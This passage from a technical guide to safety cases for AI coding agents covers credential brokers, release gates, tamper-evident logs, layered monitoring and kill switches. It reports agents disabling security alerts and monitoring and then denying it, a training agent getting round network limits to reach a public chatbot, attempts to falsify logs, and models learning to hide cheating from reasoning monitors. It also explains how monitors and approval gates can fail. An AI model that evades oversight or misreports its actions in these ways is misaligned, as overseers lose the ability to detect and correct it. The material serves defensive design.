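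Passing work between agents makes revocation harder. Suppose the payroll agent asks a second agent to check how a library rounds overtime payments. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) presents a broker that would issue the second agent a short-lived token covering only that subtask. The token works only for the running program it was issued to, and only that program can delegate the work further. If the company revokes the payroll agent's token, every token derived from it stops working.

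The second agent also has to prove its identity. *AI Identity* (2026) describes identity documents that the infrastructure issues to running programs, so that an agent doesn't need a stored password. In one version, the agent exchanges this document for access to a vault, a protected store of secrets, and retrieves what it needs. The agent then has the secret, which a broker is meant to prevent. It would be safer for the broker to check the agent's identity and retrieve the secret without giving it to the agent.

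None of these measures shows why the agent is making a request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that even a token tied to a cryptographic key doesn't prove that the model chose a tool for an authorised purpose. If the payroll agent is allowed to read salary records for a repair, it can also read them for other reasons.

### Terok's credential vault and git gate

In *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) combine a broker with a barrier for code. They wanted agents to work for long periods without asking permission for each command. Terok, their open-source software, runs each task in its own container and keeps credentials in a vault outside it. When the agent contacts an outside service, a proxy inserts the real credential. If the computer has a security chip called a TPM, Terok uses it to encrypt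 the stored credentials.

One of those secrets is the key that the agent's software uses to reach its AI model. Vyskočil and colleagues observe that this key has to be hidden from the program that uses it. In March 2026, attackers tried to steal such keys by tampering with LiteLLM, a widely used software package.

Terok's barrier for code is the git gate, named after the most common system for recording changes to code. It is a local copy of the project's repository that the agent gets instead of the shared one. The agent can save changes and create branches there freely. A person then inspects the result and decides what to forward to the shared repository. Terok also creates a separate login key for each project, so the company can cancel it without disabling an engineer's own key.

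Vyskočil and colleagues treat the agent, its instructions and its code as untrusted. They trust the host computer, its kernel and the isolation software, and leave escapes from the container out of scope. They report no measurements of how well Terok resists attack. They acknowledge that checking the agent's code is burdensome and difficult, especially if the agent is trying to hide something. The gate requires a person to forward the code, but it can't ensure that they read it properly.

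### Writing a program without the credentials to run it

An agent that uses websites usually chooses each action after reading the current page. The agent is logged in as the user, so text on a page can influence what it does with the user's account. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe Baya, a system that first has a coding agent write a complete program from the user's request and a list of operations the website supports. The coding agent has no credentials or network access and never sees the live site, so it tests the program against simulated responses.

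A separate engine then runs the program with the user's credentials. Text from the website can supply a value, such as a price, or determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add an operation. If the program fails, the coding agent receives an error message and can revise the program up to three times. The message must not include anything from the site's pages, since an attacker could put instructions for the coding agent in them.

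Baya completed 77.8 percent of 581 ordinary tasks. A conventional agent with a browser and the same list of operations completed 66.7 percent, and one with only a browser completed 55.1 percent. On a benchmark with 84 prompt-injection attacks, no attack succeeded against Baya, while the success rates against the conventional agents were 16.2 and 25.5 percent. Baya took about 327 seconds per task, nearly four times as long as the conventional agent with the same operations.

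Chow and colleagues had to list each website's operations by hand, which would be laborious for an agent that visits many sites. Baya also can't handle a request such as "do whatever my boss's latest email says", because the steps are unknown until the agent reads the email. And it doesn't stop a seller from writing a misleading description that leads the program to buy the wrong product.

For a safety case, a more serious limitation is that Chow and colleagues were defending against people who put text on websites, not against the model that writes the program. If that model writes a harmful program, the engine will run it with the user's credentials. The division still helps because the whole program exists before anyone connects it to a credential, so the payroll company could have a separate checker read the program first and reject any operation the task doesn't require.

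### Signing keys and build provenance

The company needs to ensure that the live payroll service accepts only code that has passed the release gate. It can use a digital signature, which someone makes with a secret signing key and anyone can check with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since someone signed it with that secret key.

The company can keep the signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs files but never releases the key. This prevents an agent from copying the key, but the module will sign anything an authorised program sends it. The company therefore has to restrict which program may use the module and specify what that program checks before it requests a signature.

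With two-person approval, one stolen account isn't enough to get a file signed. The release program requests a signature from the module only after two people have approved the same file, each with their own key. Neither should be the person who assigned the work to the agent. If an engineer lets an agent use their logged-in computer, the agent may also be able to approve files in their name, so the keys should be on small devices that a person has to touch to give approval.

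*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for agents' credentials. The agent's key stays in hardware, a person signs a mandate stating what the agent may do, and some actions need individual approval. The records link each action to a credential and to the person who authorised it. At the payroll company, the key would identify the agent's work but would not let the agent release anything.

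A signature still doesn't show how the company built the program from its source code. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework, uses the term provenance for a record of what went into a build and which system carried it out. SLSA's *Build* guidance defines four levels:

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A record of how the package was built | Helps prevent mistakes, but is easy to forge |
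| 2 | A hosted build system creates and signs the record | Reveals tampering after the build |
| 3 | Builds cannot influence one another, and build steps cannot reach the signing secret | Prevents most tampering during the build |

The payroll company should aim for level 3, because an agent's patch can include instructions that run during the build. At level 2, those instructions might reach the secret that signs the provenance, and the agent could then forge the record of its own work. Level 3 usually requires significant changes to the build system.

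SLSA describes forging a level 3 record as "beyond the capabilities of most adversaries". That gives less assurance when the code comes from a model that finds new software flaws better than most people do, so the company should state in the safety case which abilities it assumes the model has.

Provenance also doesn't show whether code is correct. If the agent's patch miscalculates overtime, the build system can still produce a complete and accurate record of how the program was built.

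### Certificates that tie approval to evidence

Suppose the tests cover one version of a patch, a manager approves a summary of that version, and the company deploys a slightly later one. Every check passed, but the deployed version was never tested. The company can prevent this by requiring every test result and approval to include a digital fingerprint of the program, which is a short code that changes if any part of the file changes.

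He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, extend this idea to any important action that an agent proposes, such as deploying code or changing a firewall. The agent holds no credentials for the systems it wants to change. Software turns its proposal into a precise description of the action, with its target and a plan for reversing it. Another component collects the evidence, such as test results, and computes its fingerprint. The system then calculates how serious the consequences could be:

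*R* = α*B* + β*P* + γ*D* + δ*I* + η*U*

Here *B* is the number of systems affected, *P* the extra privileges needed, *D* the sensitivity of the data, *I* the difficulty of undoing the action and *U* the uncertainty in the evidence. Engineers set the weights α to η by replaying past incidents and comparing the results with experts' judgments.

The score helps to determine who must approve the action. Restarting a small service needs only an automatic policy check. Undoing a deployment also needs approval from a group of automated reviewers, which hold no credentials. Changing a firewall requires approval from those reviewers and signatures from several people. The system never lets an agent delete an audit log on its own authority.

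If the proposal passes, an admission service signs a certificate containing the action, the evidence's fingerprint, the approvals and an expiry time. A broker then checks the certificate and looks for changes since the approval. It refuses if the target system has changed too much, if the company has cancelled the certificate or, for serious actions, if it can't find out whether the certificate is still valid. Otherwise it performs the action with credentials limited to that purpose.

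He and Yu built a prototype and ran it on one workstation. They had three engineers label the correct decision for each of 500 proposed actions, then ran the set five times. An ordinary policy check typically took 1.84 milliseconds, review by three automated reviewers took 185 milliseconds, and the broker's final check took 0.15 milliseconds. Cancellations reached the brokers within 12.4 milliseconds in 95 percent of cases. The system chose the same approval route as the engineers 96.8 percent of the time and needed 68.2 percent fewer human approvals than sending every action to a person would.

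The prototype also had an unsafe admission rate of 0.4 percent, meaning that some actions received certificates even though they violated policy or the user's intentions. At that rate, a company that admits 10,000 actions a year would admit about 40 unsafe ones. The true rate could be higher, because the 2,500 attempts were repetitions of 500 cases.

These measurements suggest that checking certificates would add little delay. They don't show that the design is secure on real infrastructure, because the prototype only simulated the systems it was supposed to change, and much of its evidence came from recorded or artificial data. He and Yu assume in their security argument that the real systems accept changes only from the broker. If an old administrator account can still change the payroll service directly, the certificate offers no protection. Their four case studies, including one on deploying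 a generated patch, explain how the design should work but don't report on deployments.

A certificate also can't correct false evidence. If a monitoring program wrongly reports that the tests passed and signs the report, the certificate will contain the same error.

### One patch from commit to production

Suppose the payroll agent has finished its repair to the overtime calculation. The company could combine the controls above as follows:

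| Step | Who holds the key | What happens if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saves the patch to a quarantine repository | The agent has a credential for this run and branch, and the broker has the repository's real token | The broker refuses the change |
| An engineer reviews the patch and forwards it | The engineer has a personal approval key | The agent must submit a new version for a new review |
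| The build system creates the program | A protected part of the build system has the provenance key | The program has no valid provenance and cannot proceed |
| The grading machine tests the program | The grading service has a key for signing results | The release program rejects the patch |
| A second engineer and the payroll manager approve the release | Each has a personal approval key | The release program does not request a certificate |
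| The release program obtains a certificate | The hardware security module has the release key | The program stays out of production |
| The deployment broker installs the program | The broker has the credential for the live service | The old version keeps running |

The agent has only the first credential, and the company can revoke it as soon as the agent submits the patch. No later step relies on the agent's own report that the tests passed. The separation holds only if the agent can't change the code that performs these steps.

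Now suppose the second engineer notices a misspelled label on the payslip after the tests, and someone corrects it. The new program has a different fingerprint, so the release program rejects the old test results. The company has to build and test the program again, and both approvers have to sign again. The release program requires this even for a spelling mistake because it can't distinguish a harmless correction from a change to someone's salary. If the tests take minutes, the company loses little by repeating them.

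Suppose instead that both approvers sign at 11 o'clock, and at noon the company learns that a library in the program has a serious security flaw. The security team cancels the certificate. When the deployment broker checks the certificate at two, it refuses to install the program. Without that check, the broker could put a program with a known flaw into production because the approvers had signed before the company learned of the flaw.

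If everything passes, the deployment broker first installs the program for a small group of employees and compares their payments with independently calculated ones. If it finds an error, it restores the old version. It can't undo payments that have already reached employees' bank accounts, so the company should run the comparison before it sends any money.

Emergencies are the hardest case for this process. If the old version is about to underpay everyone, a manager will want to skip some checks. For such cases, He and Yu recommend sending emergency actions through the same system, with narrower permissions, short-lived certificates and a compulsory review afterwards. The company should decide in advance who can authorise this route, because an agent that can declare an emergency could use the route for ordinary releases.

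### Releasing the model that was tested

The same rules apply to releasing a model. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. If a developer tests a model on Monday, trains it further on Tuesday to make it less likely to refuse harmless requests, and releases it on Wednesday, Monday's safety results describe a model with different weights from the one released. The same problem can arise if the developer tests the full model but releases a compressed version to save money.

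The developer can put the weights' fingerprint in every test report and require the systems that run the model to check that the weights match it. The report should also identify the harness, the system prompt and any safeguards that the tests relied on. In OpenAI's experiments, the production harness and prompt made attacks on infrastructure much rarer, so a copy with the same weights but a different setup could be much less safe than the system that was tested.

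A developer also needs a gate before internal use, which can give the model access to many more systems than testing did. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), writes that the company introduced a "mandatory alignment-evaluation gate" for Astra before wider internal use. Lehane doesn't say what result the model had to achieve or who could grant an exception, and a reviewer would need to know both.

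The developer also has to make such a gate hard to bypass. If any researcher with access to the weights can start the model on an internal server, they can skip the evaluation. The servers should block any weights that lack a valid certificate for that stage. The generating model shouldn't hold the key that signs the certificate, write the only summary that the approvers read, or choose which test results to include.

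Fingerprints work well for a model whose weights stay fixed. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), today's large language models generally don't change their weights while serving users. Developers collect feedback, train a new version and test it before release. A model that remembers a user's name usually looks it up in stored text, without changing its weights.

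Continual learning would end this arrangement, because the model's weights would change as people used it. The article gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that learns from users' corrections. Users occasionally object when it refuses a request, some for legitimate reasons. The model may gradually learn to comply whenever someone objects, and after six months the results of its original refusal tests would no longer describe its behavior. According to the article, this kind of learning isn't yet used at scale in the most advanced models.

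The article suggests recording every update, limiting how far a model may drift from the version evaluators tested, and retesting it when it exceeds that limit. A fingerprint can't measure this drift because even the smallest update changes the fingerprint completely. The developer would have to compare the model's behaviour or internal workings instead, and the article describes the methods for this as immature. If the model learns from the tests, testing more often may teach it to pass them rather than to behave safely.

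A simpler option is to let one copy of the model learn while users work with a frozen copy. The developer could test the learning copy every week and release it if it passed. Users would wait up to about a week for improvements, but each version they used would have its own safety evidence.

### When approval becomes routine clicking

All these release gates depend on people at some point, and people stop paying attention when they have too much to approve. Vyskočil and colleagues expect that most developers who are asked to approve every command will eventually choose "allow all".

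*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced one permission request during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

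The testers worked in an artificial environment and had less to lose than on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting an automatic alternative. Even so, the fall from 17 to 5 percent is hard to explain without fatigue.

Adding a second approver doesn't solve the problem if both are tired. If each catches 13.6 percent of dangerous requests and their mistakes are independent, together they catch about 25 percent. Two careful reviewers who each catch 80 percent would together catch 96 percent. Giving reviewers conditions in which they can pay attention is therefore more important than adding approvers.

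Some systems ask people for approval less often. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84 percent in its own use, because the agent could act within set limits without asking. Terok's gate lets a person review the finished code instead of every step. The system by He and Yu sends only the more serious actions to people.

People also seem to review larger decisions more carefully. Users of Anthropic's agent reject 39 percent of its proposed plans, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they dislike it, not because it is unsafe, but they are at least reading it. A release decision is more like a plan than a permission request, provided the approvers see the actual change and its test results. He and Yu want approvers to see a structured description of the action and its evidence instead of the agent's reasoning, but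 they haven't measured whether this helps. They accept that people under pressure may still approve careless changes.

Another reply is to let software decide, as Anthropic's auto mode does by using a classifier to judge each action. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. The testers refused only 6 of the dangerous commands it allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. For routine commands, this is a strong argument for the classifier.

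The case for using the classifier as a release gate is weaker. If an agent made 20 dangerous attempts and the classifier independently had an 89 percent chance of catching each one, at least one would get through about 90 percent of the time. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user. A user who has just seen several blocks may be more alert than the testers were, but stopping the run would be safer for a release system. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

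Bhati raises a related objection to automatic review. If one model writes a change and another approves it, it is unclear what independent evidence remains. But if a person had to read every line, the company could change its code only as fast as its reviewers could read. At Google, the author of an average code change already spends about 60 minutes getting it through review. Bhati suggests matching the checks to the risk of each change. A documentation fix might need very little, while a high-risk change might need automatic code analysis, tests written by people, review by the team responsible for the code and a trial release.

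For the payroll company, this could mean two human approvals a day instead of two hundred. The company can also test whether the approvers are paying attention by occasionally giving them a patch with a known fault, in a system that can't release it. If they approve it, the company should stop counting their signatures as strong evidence in the safety case and send them fewer decisions.

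## Monitoring, tamper-proof records and the power to stop a run

Release gates check an agent's work after the agent finishes. An agent can do harm hours before that, so the developer also has to monitor each run as it happens and be able to stop it. Both depend on a record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot write or alter.

### What makes a record independent

An agent's own account of its work is not a tamper-proof record, because the agent can misreport what it did. On 6 October 2026, an OpenAI agent migrating a program removed the company's monitoring system and then told the user that it hadn't, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*.

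Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, distinguish hard evidence from soft evidence. A checking program can accept or reject hard evidence without trusting anything the model wrote, for example by rerunning the tests. Soft evidence, in which they include a model's written reasoning, depends on trusting the model. Of the 12 agent systems they examined, only 2 documented anything like a rule that a task doesn't count as finished until there is hard evidence for it.

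The harness is a natural place to write the log, because every tool call passes through it. For the payroll agent, the harness can record each command before passing it on, and the result when it comes back. But one command may start a script that opens a hundred files, and the harness records only the command. The host, the machine that runs the sandbox, can record each file opened and each network connection made. If the host's log contains a connection that no command in the harness's log explains, someone should investigate.

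The host should send each log entry off the machine immediately. If the log stays in the sandbox until the end of an eight-hour run, an agent that gains control of the sandbox in the seventh hour can rewrite everything logged up to then. Sending each entry out within a second means the agent can alter only the last second's entries, and it also preserves the record if the machine crashes. The receiving service should let the host add entries but not change or delete them.

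OpenAI found that its models' attempts to falsify records did not change the logs of its graders and monitors, which supports this arrangement. But this finding covers only the attempts OpenAI noticed, and a successful falsification would be harder to notice than a failed one.

### Write-once storage and hash chains

OpenAI's September guidelines for reinforcement learning recommend keeping agents' transcripts in tamper-proof form, for instance in write-once storage, The Indian Express reports. A program can add a file to such storage, but the service then blocks any change or deletion until a set date. In the strictest settings, even administrators cannot override this. A password logged by accident also stays there until that date, so the harness has to remove secrets before it sends an entry.

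A hash chain reveals changes to a log, wherever the log is stored. Ng and colleagues define it with the formula *h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁), where *e*ᵢ is the content of entry *i*, *H* is a function that computes a digital fingerprint, and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's fingerprint. Each fingerprint therefore depends on all the earlier entries.

Suppose the payroll agent's log has three entries, and someone later changes the second to "10:05 Agent runs the practice tests". The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

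| Original entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 Agent opens the overtime code | 7c1 | 7c1 |
| 10:05 Agent requests the salary database and is refused | e40 | 3fa |
| 10:09 Agent submits its repair | 92b | 5d8 |

A checking program that recomputes the second fingerprint gets 3fa, but the log contains e40, which exposes the edit. If the editor also replaces e40 with 3fa, the check fails at the third entry, because 92b was computed from e40. But an editor who can rewrite the whole log can also replace 92b with 5d8, which makes the chain consistent again.

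The company therefore needs a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere the editor cannot write to, such as a write-once store under a different account. If that copy is 92b and the log now ends in 5d8, someone has altered the log. The company can also use the copy to detect whether an editor has deleted the last entries, since the shorter chain would still be valid on its own.

Neither technique reveals an action that nobody recorded. To detect a logger that has stopped working, the host can send a short message every minute even when nothing happens, and the receiving service can raise an alarm when the messages stop.

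### OpenAI's four layers of monitoring

Monitoring means examining these records for signs of trouble. In March 2026, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed sessions only after they had ended, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). It therefore could not interrupt misbehaviour. OpenAI has also admitted that its misalignment monitors were not active in the cybersecurity evaluations where the July incident began, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026).

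OpenAI described a larger system on 29 October. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI set out its four layers, each of which uses more computing power on fewer cases than the one before:

| Layer | What it examines |
|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | Patterns in the numbers inside the model as it works |
| 1. Reviewer model | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use |
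| 2. Investigating agent | The wider history of the case, with the option of running code in an isolated environment |
| 3. Automated investigation, for sensitive work | The transcript alongside network logs and other measurements, before deciding whether to alert a person |

OpenAI tuned the probes to miss as little as possible, which also produces more false alarms. It also sends the reviewer a random 5 percent of the activity that the probes did not flag. A sample like this lets a developer estimate how many problems the probes miss and calculate the upper limit that a safety case needs. If the probes leave a million steps unflagged, the reviewer reads 50,000 of them. Ten real problems in the sample would suggest about 200 in the million. If the reviewer finds none, the developer can be 95 percent confident that there are fewer than about 60, provided the reviewer recognises a problem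 when it reads one.

For reinforcement learning on frontier models and internal use of Codex, the reviewer checks each turn of the agent's work when the turn ends, without probes screening it first. OpenAI is moving towards checking this activity at least every 30 minutes.

OpenAI's monitoring system covers every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw* (2026) reports that OpenAI's replay of the July incident suggests the system would have raised the alarm in time, but that outside reviewers have found gaps in the company's monitoring.

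In August, OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the monitored inference, which is the running of a model to produce output. The figure varies widely between workloads. It applies only to the inference being monitored, so a company that monitors 30 percent of its inference compute would add 6 percent to its total inference compute. OpenAI has not disclosed what share it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

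Monitoring in layers saves computing power. If a full investigation takes as much as the work it examines, investigating every case would double the total, while investigating one case in twenty would add 5 percent.

### Alerts that a coding agent could switch off

Monitors are software, and coding agents help maintain the software at AI companies. Three days before the incident with the false denial, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent had disabled automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. According to Engadget, a staff member had told the agent not to send any messages about its task, and the agent gave this instruction as its reason. OpenAI said that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation for its agents' behaviour and was assessing whether they have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*).

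An agent that can write to the alert settings can do the same damage by misreading an instruction as by trying to avoid scrutiny, so the design should depend less on why an agent acts than on what it can access. The map of what the model can change should include these settings, and any change to them should need the security team's approval, whoever proposes it. The team also needs a way to tell when alerts have been switched off. Sending a harmless test alert through the whole chain every hour would reveal this within the hour.

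### Keeping the model's reasoning away from graders

Many current models write out their reasoning step by step, in what is called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor can use this text to catch cheating, because a model that intends to cheat often writes that it will. Developers may be tempted to use the same text in training, giving a low score to any attempt whose reasoning mentions cheating.

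But the score then depends on what the model writes as well as on what it does. Suppose the model attempts a task 1,000 times and cheats successfully in 100 attempts, and in 90 of those it writes about cheating in its reasoning. A grader that reads the reasoning rejects the 90 and rewards the other 10. Training then discourages open cheating but reinforces cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention. If this continues, the model may still cheat while the monitor finds less and less to flag.

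OpenAI's 2025 research on penalising models for suspicious reasoning concluded that the approach "does not eliminate all misbehavior and can cause a model to hide its intent", as quoted by The Next Web. The developer would still face some of the misbehaviour and would find it harder to detect. OpenAI's September guidelines therefore say that automated graders should not be able to see a model's reasoning.

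A developer can easily expose a model's reasoning to graders by accident during training. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, discusses OpenAI's discovery that this had happened in some of the training of its recent models. OpenAI presented evidence that the exposure had not damaged its ability to monitor the models, and Redwood mostly agreed with the analysis. A developer can guard against this mistake by having the harness remove the reasoning before anything reaches a grader, and by planting a marked phrase in some test transcripts to check that no grader receives it.

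Monitors can still read the reasoning if their verdicts do not feed into the score, though some pressure to evade them remains. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company tracks misalignment flags during reinforcement learning and uses them in deciding whether to continue or modify a run. A developer that kept abandoning flagged runs until one produced no flags would also be selecting for models that avoid flags. This selection is much weaker because the developer makes one choice per run instead of scoring every attempt, but the safety case should report how many runs the developer abandoned and why.

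A model's reasoning can become less informative for other reasons too. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, GPT-6 Astra's model card reported a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's reasoning can be monitored compared with previous models. Suspicious reasoning is still a good reason to raise an alert, but a responder needs the harness's and host's records of what the agent did before dismissing one, because innocent-looking reasoning is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

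### The 30-minute rule

In August, OpenAI said that when its monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". In OpenAI's wording, people make the pause, although The Next Web described the run as stopping when the time is up.

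The rule rightly puts the burden of proof on those who want a run to continue. Responders can seldom show during an incident that something is wrong, and the rule lets them pause a run without doing so. In June, on-call staff advised letting the ExploitGym evaluation continue after an alert. Under this rule, they would have needed conclusive evidence that the alert was false.

The half hour is only part of the total delay. OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags a concern, and some checks may soon be up to 30 minutes apart. If each step takes its full time, an agent could act for 90 minutes before anyone pauses it. A safety case should state this total and describe what the agent could do in that time. A pause after 90 minutes may still interrupt an intrusion that takes a day, but a wrong salary payment leaves the bank in seconds, so the company needs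 an enforcement layer that blocks such a payment before it is sent.

### The training run that reached the internet in September 2026

The incident on 20 September tested these arrangements. An agent in training was using an offline search tool to try to identify the author of a blog post. When its searches failed, it looked for ways around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot through a gap in them. It sent the chatbot a test question and then 18 requests for help with the task, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

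Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* gives the timeline from OpenAI's report. The monitoring system flagged the breach about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. An automatic stop should then have ended the run but did not. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

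By that count, the agent had about 165 minutes between reaching the chatbot and the end of the run. Detection took 15 minutes and finding a responder took 3, so nearly 90 percent of the time passed after a person had begun to look into the alert. If the alert had the highest priority, the 30-minute rule OpenAI had published a month earlier called for a pause about two hours sooner. Faster detection would have helped much less than a faster decision or a working automatic stop.

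OpenAI said its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that "monitoring would detect attempts that succeeded". The first assumption was false. The second held for this run, but OpenAI's later review found other agents that had reached outside services in a similar way, and the monitoring had not always given these cases the expected severity. The process for reviewing alerts also sometimes treated an agent's failure to get the information it was seeking as a failure to get out, although its requests had reached outside services. An alert form should record separately whether the boundary held and whether the agent gained anything by crossing it.

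OpenAI revised its response procedures and decided not to resume training the model involved. It also improved its shutdown systems during the 11-day pause in frontier training that followed, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

### How Control Room stops a run

On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping the use of models in its research. As Raj describes it, a research job first gets an identification number from Control Room. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop a job, someone marks its number as terminated, and the engine refuses all later requests from that job.

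OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because every request must pass through one of the engines' few uniform paths, whereas research code is decentralised and changes constantly. This design applies Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor to AI inference. To ensure the check is always invoked, OpenAI also looks continually for models running outside the system, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

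Control Room fails closed, so the engines refuse every request if it becomes unavailable. An agent that disabled it would therefore stop its own work along with everyone else's. An ordinary fault can also halt research across the company, and engineers will then be under pressure to build a way around the system. When OpenAI announced Control Room, this mode already applied to frontier research, and the company was about to extend it to the rest.

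Infostart's *35 másodperc alatt állíthatja le az elszabaduló AI-t az OpenAI új rendszere* (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that the system halts a model's output "within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene". The delay comes from a cache, which stores recent answers temporarily so that Control Room doesn't have to process every request afresh. An engine may therefore briefly act on an old permission. During a 35-second delay, an agent that makes a tool call every five seconds could make seven more calls, and 1,000 such agents could make 7,000. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

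In the September case, 35 seconds would have been about 0.4 percent of the time the agent had. The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, and OpenAI has published no independent test of the figure.

CIOL also notes that the research process may keep running after it loses access to the model. A script the agent started earlier, for example, could continue without further output from the model. For the payroll agent, a complete stop would also cancel the run's credentials, close its network connections and freeze the sandbox. Freezing it is better than deleting it because investigators may need the contents of the machine's memory.

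### Who may stop a run, and what false alarms cost

Serious misbehaviour is rare compared with ordinary work, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, ten of which call for intervention. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand produces about 1,009 alerts, of which fewer than 1 percent are real. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 84 hours of work a day. If a second layer dismisses 99 percent of the false alerts, but also one of the nine real ones, people receive about 18 alerts, and nearly half are real.

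Whether to pause a run depends on the cost of the pause and the expected cost of a breach. If a pause wastes $20,000 of computing time and an uninterrupted breach costs $10 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real breach exceeds 0.2 percent. Even the unfiltered alerts would meet that threshold, but no company could handle a thousand pauses a day, and responders would soon dismiss alerts out of habit, as users do with permission requests. Stopping single jobs instead of whole clusters reduces the cost of each false alarm, which makes it easier for staff to act on a doubtful alert.

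Many people and systems should therefore have the power to stop a run. At OpenAI, researchers can order a stop, and so can the monitor model that accompanies the training of every frontier model. Automatic stops are useful because people get tired and may hesitate if they will have to explain to a colleague why they ruined an experiment. But an automatic stop can fail, as it did in September, so people need the same power.

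Restarting a stopped run calls for stricter rules. When OpenAI tested the long-running model earlier in 2026, it let the user review an interrupted session and resume it if the monitor had raised a false alarm. This is sensible for an engineer's routine coding session, since the user knows what they asked for, but it is weak for a training run, because the person who can clear the alert is the one who most wants the run to finish.

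Under separation of duty, the payroll company could let the monitor or any engineer stop the agent without giving a reason. To restart it, someone who does not own the task would have to read the logs from the harness and the host, then sign a short statement explaining why the alert was false or what has changed since. The company should keep this statement in the same write-once store as the logs, so that a later reviewer can compare it with what the agent did next.

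## Working out how independent the layers are

The payroll company now has a sandbox, a separate grading machine, release gates, a monitor and a way to stop a run. Each layer will sometimes fail, so the safety case relies on other layers to catch what one misses. The protection this provides depends on how often the layers fail together.

### Why multiplying failure rates misleads

Suppose the sandbox fails to stop 1 percent of the agent's harmful actions, and the monitor fails to flag 1 percent. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the failures are independent, in which case 0.01 percent of harmful actions, or one in 10,000, would get past both.

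The correct calculation multiplies the sandbox's failure rate by the monitor's failure rate among the actions that got past the sandbox. That second rate may be much higher than 1 percent. If a fault in the host machine breaks the sandbox and stops the host from sending its logs, the monitor may miss nearly everything that gets through. The company won't learn this from its tests if it tested the monitor only while the sandbox was working.

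### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have a simple way to allow for shared failures. K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe it as perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries. The model splits each layer's failures into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that disable all the layers at once, and the rest happen independently. If each of two layers fails with probability *Q*, the chance that both fail is approximately:

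β*Q* + [(1 − β)*Q*]²

Let *Q* be 1 percent and β be 10 percent. The shared part is then 0.1 percent, and the independent part is 0.9 percent squared, or 0.0081 percent. Both layers fail together about 0.108 percent of the time, nearly 11 times the 0.01 percent that simple multiplication gives.

A third layer of the same kind reduces only the independent part, so the total falls to about 0.100 percent. Three fully independent layers would all fail 0.0001 percent of the time, a thousand times less often. The company has better ways to spend its money than a third layer:

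| Change to the two layers | Chance that all layers fail |
|---|---|
| None | 0.108 percent |
| Add a third layer with the same β | 0.100 percent |
| Halve β to 5 percent | 0.059 percent |
| Halve each layer's failure rate | 0.052 percent |
| Reduce β to 1 percent | 0.020 percent |

Changing how the layers vote doesn't reduce failures from shared causes either. Rausand and Lundteigen compare a system that needs one of its two sensors to work with a system that needs two of three. The two formulas have different terms for independent failures but the same term for shared-cause failures, because the model assumes that a shared cause disables every sensor.

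### Where the value of β comes from

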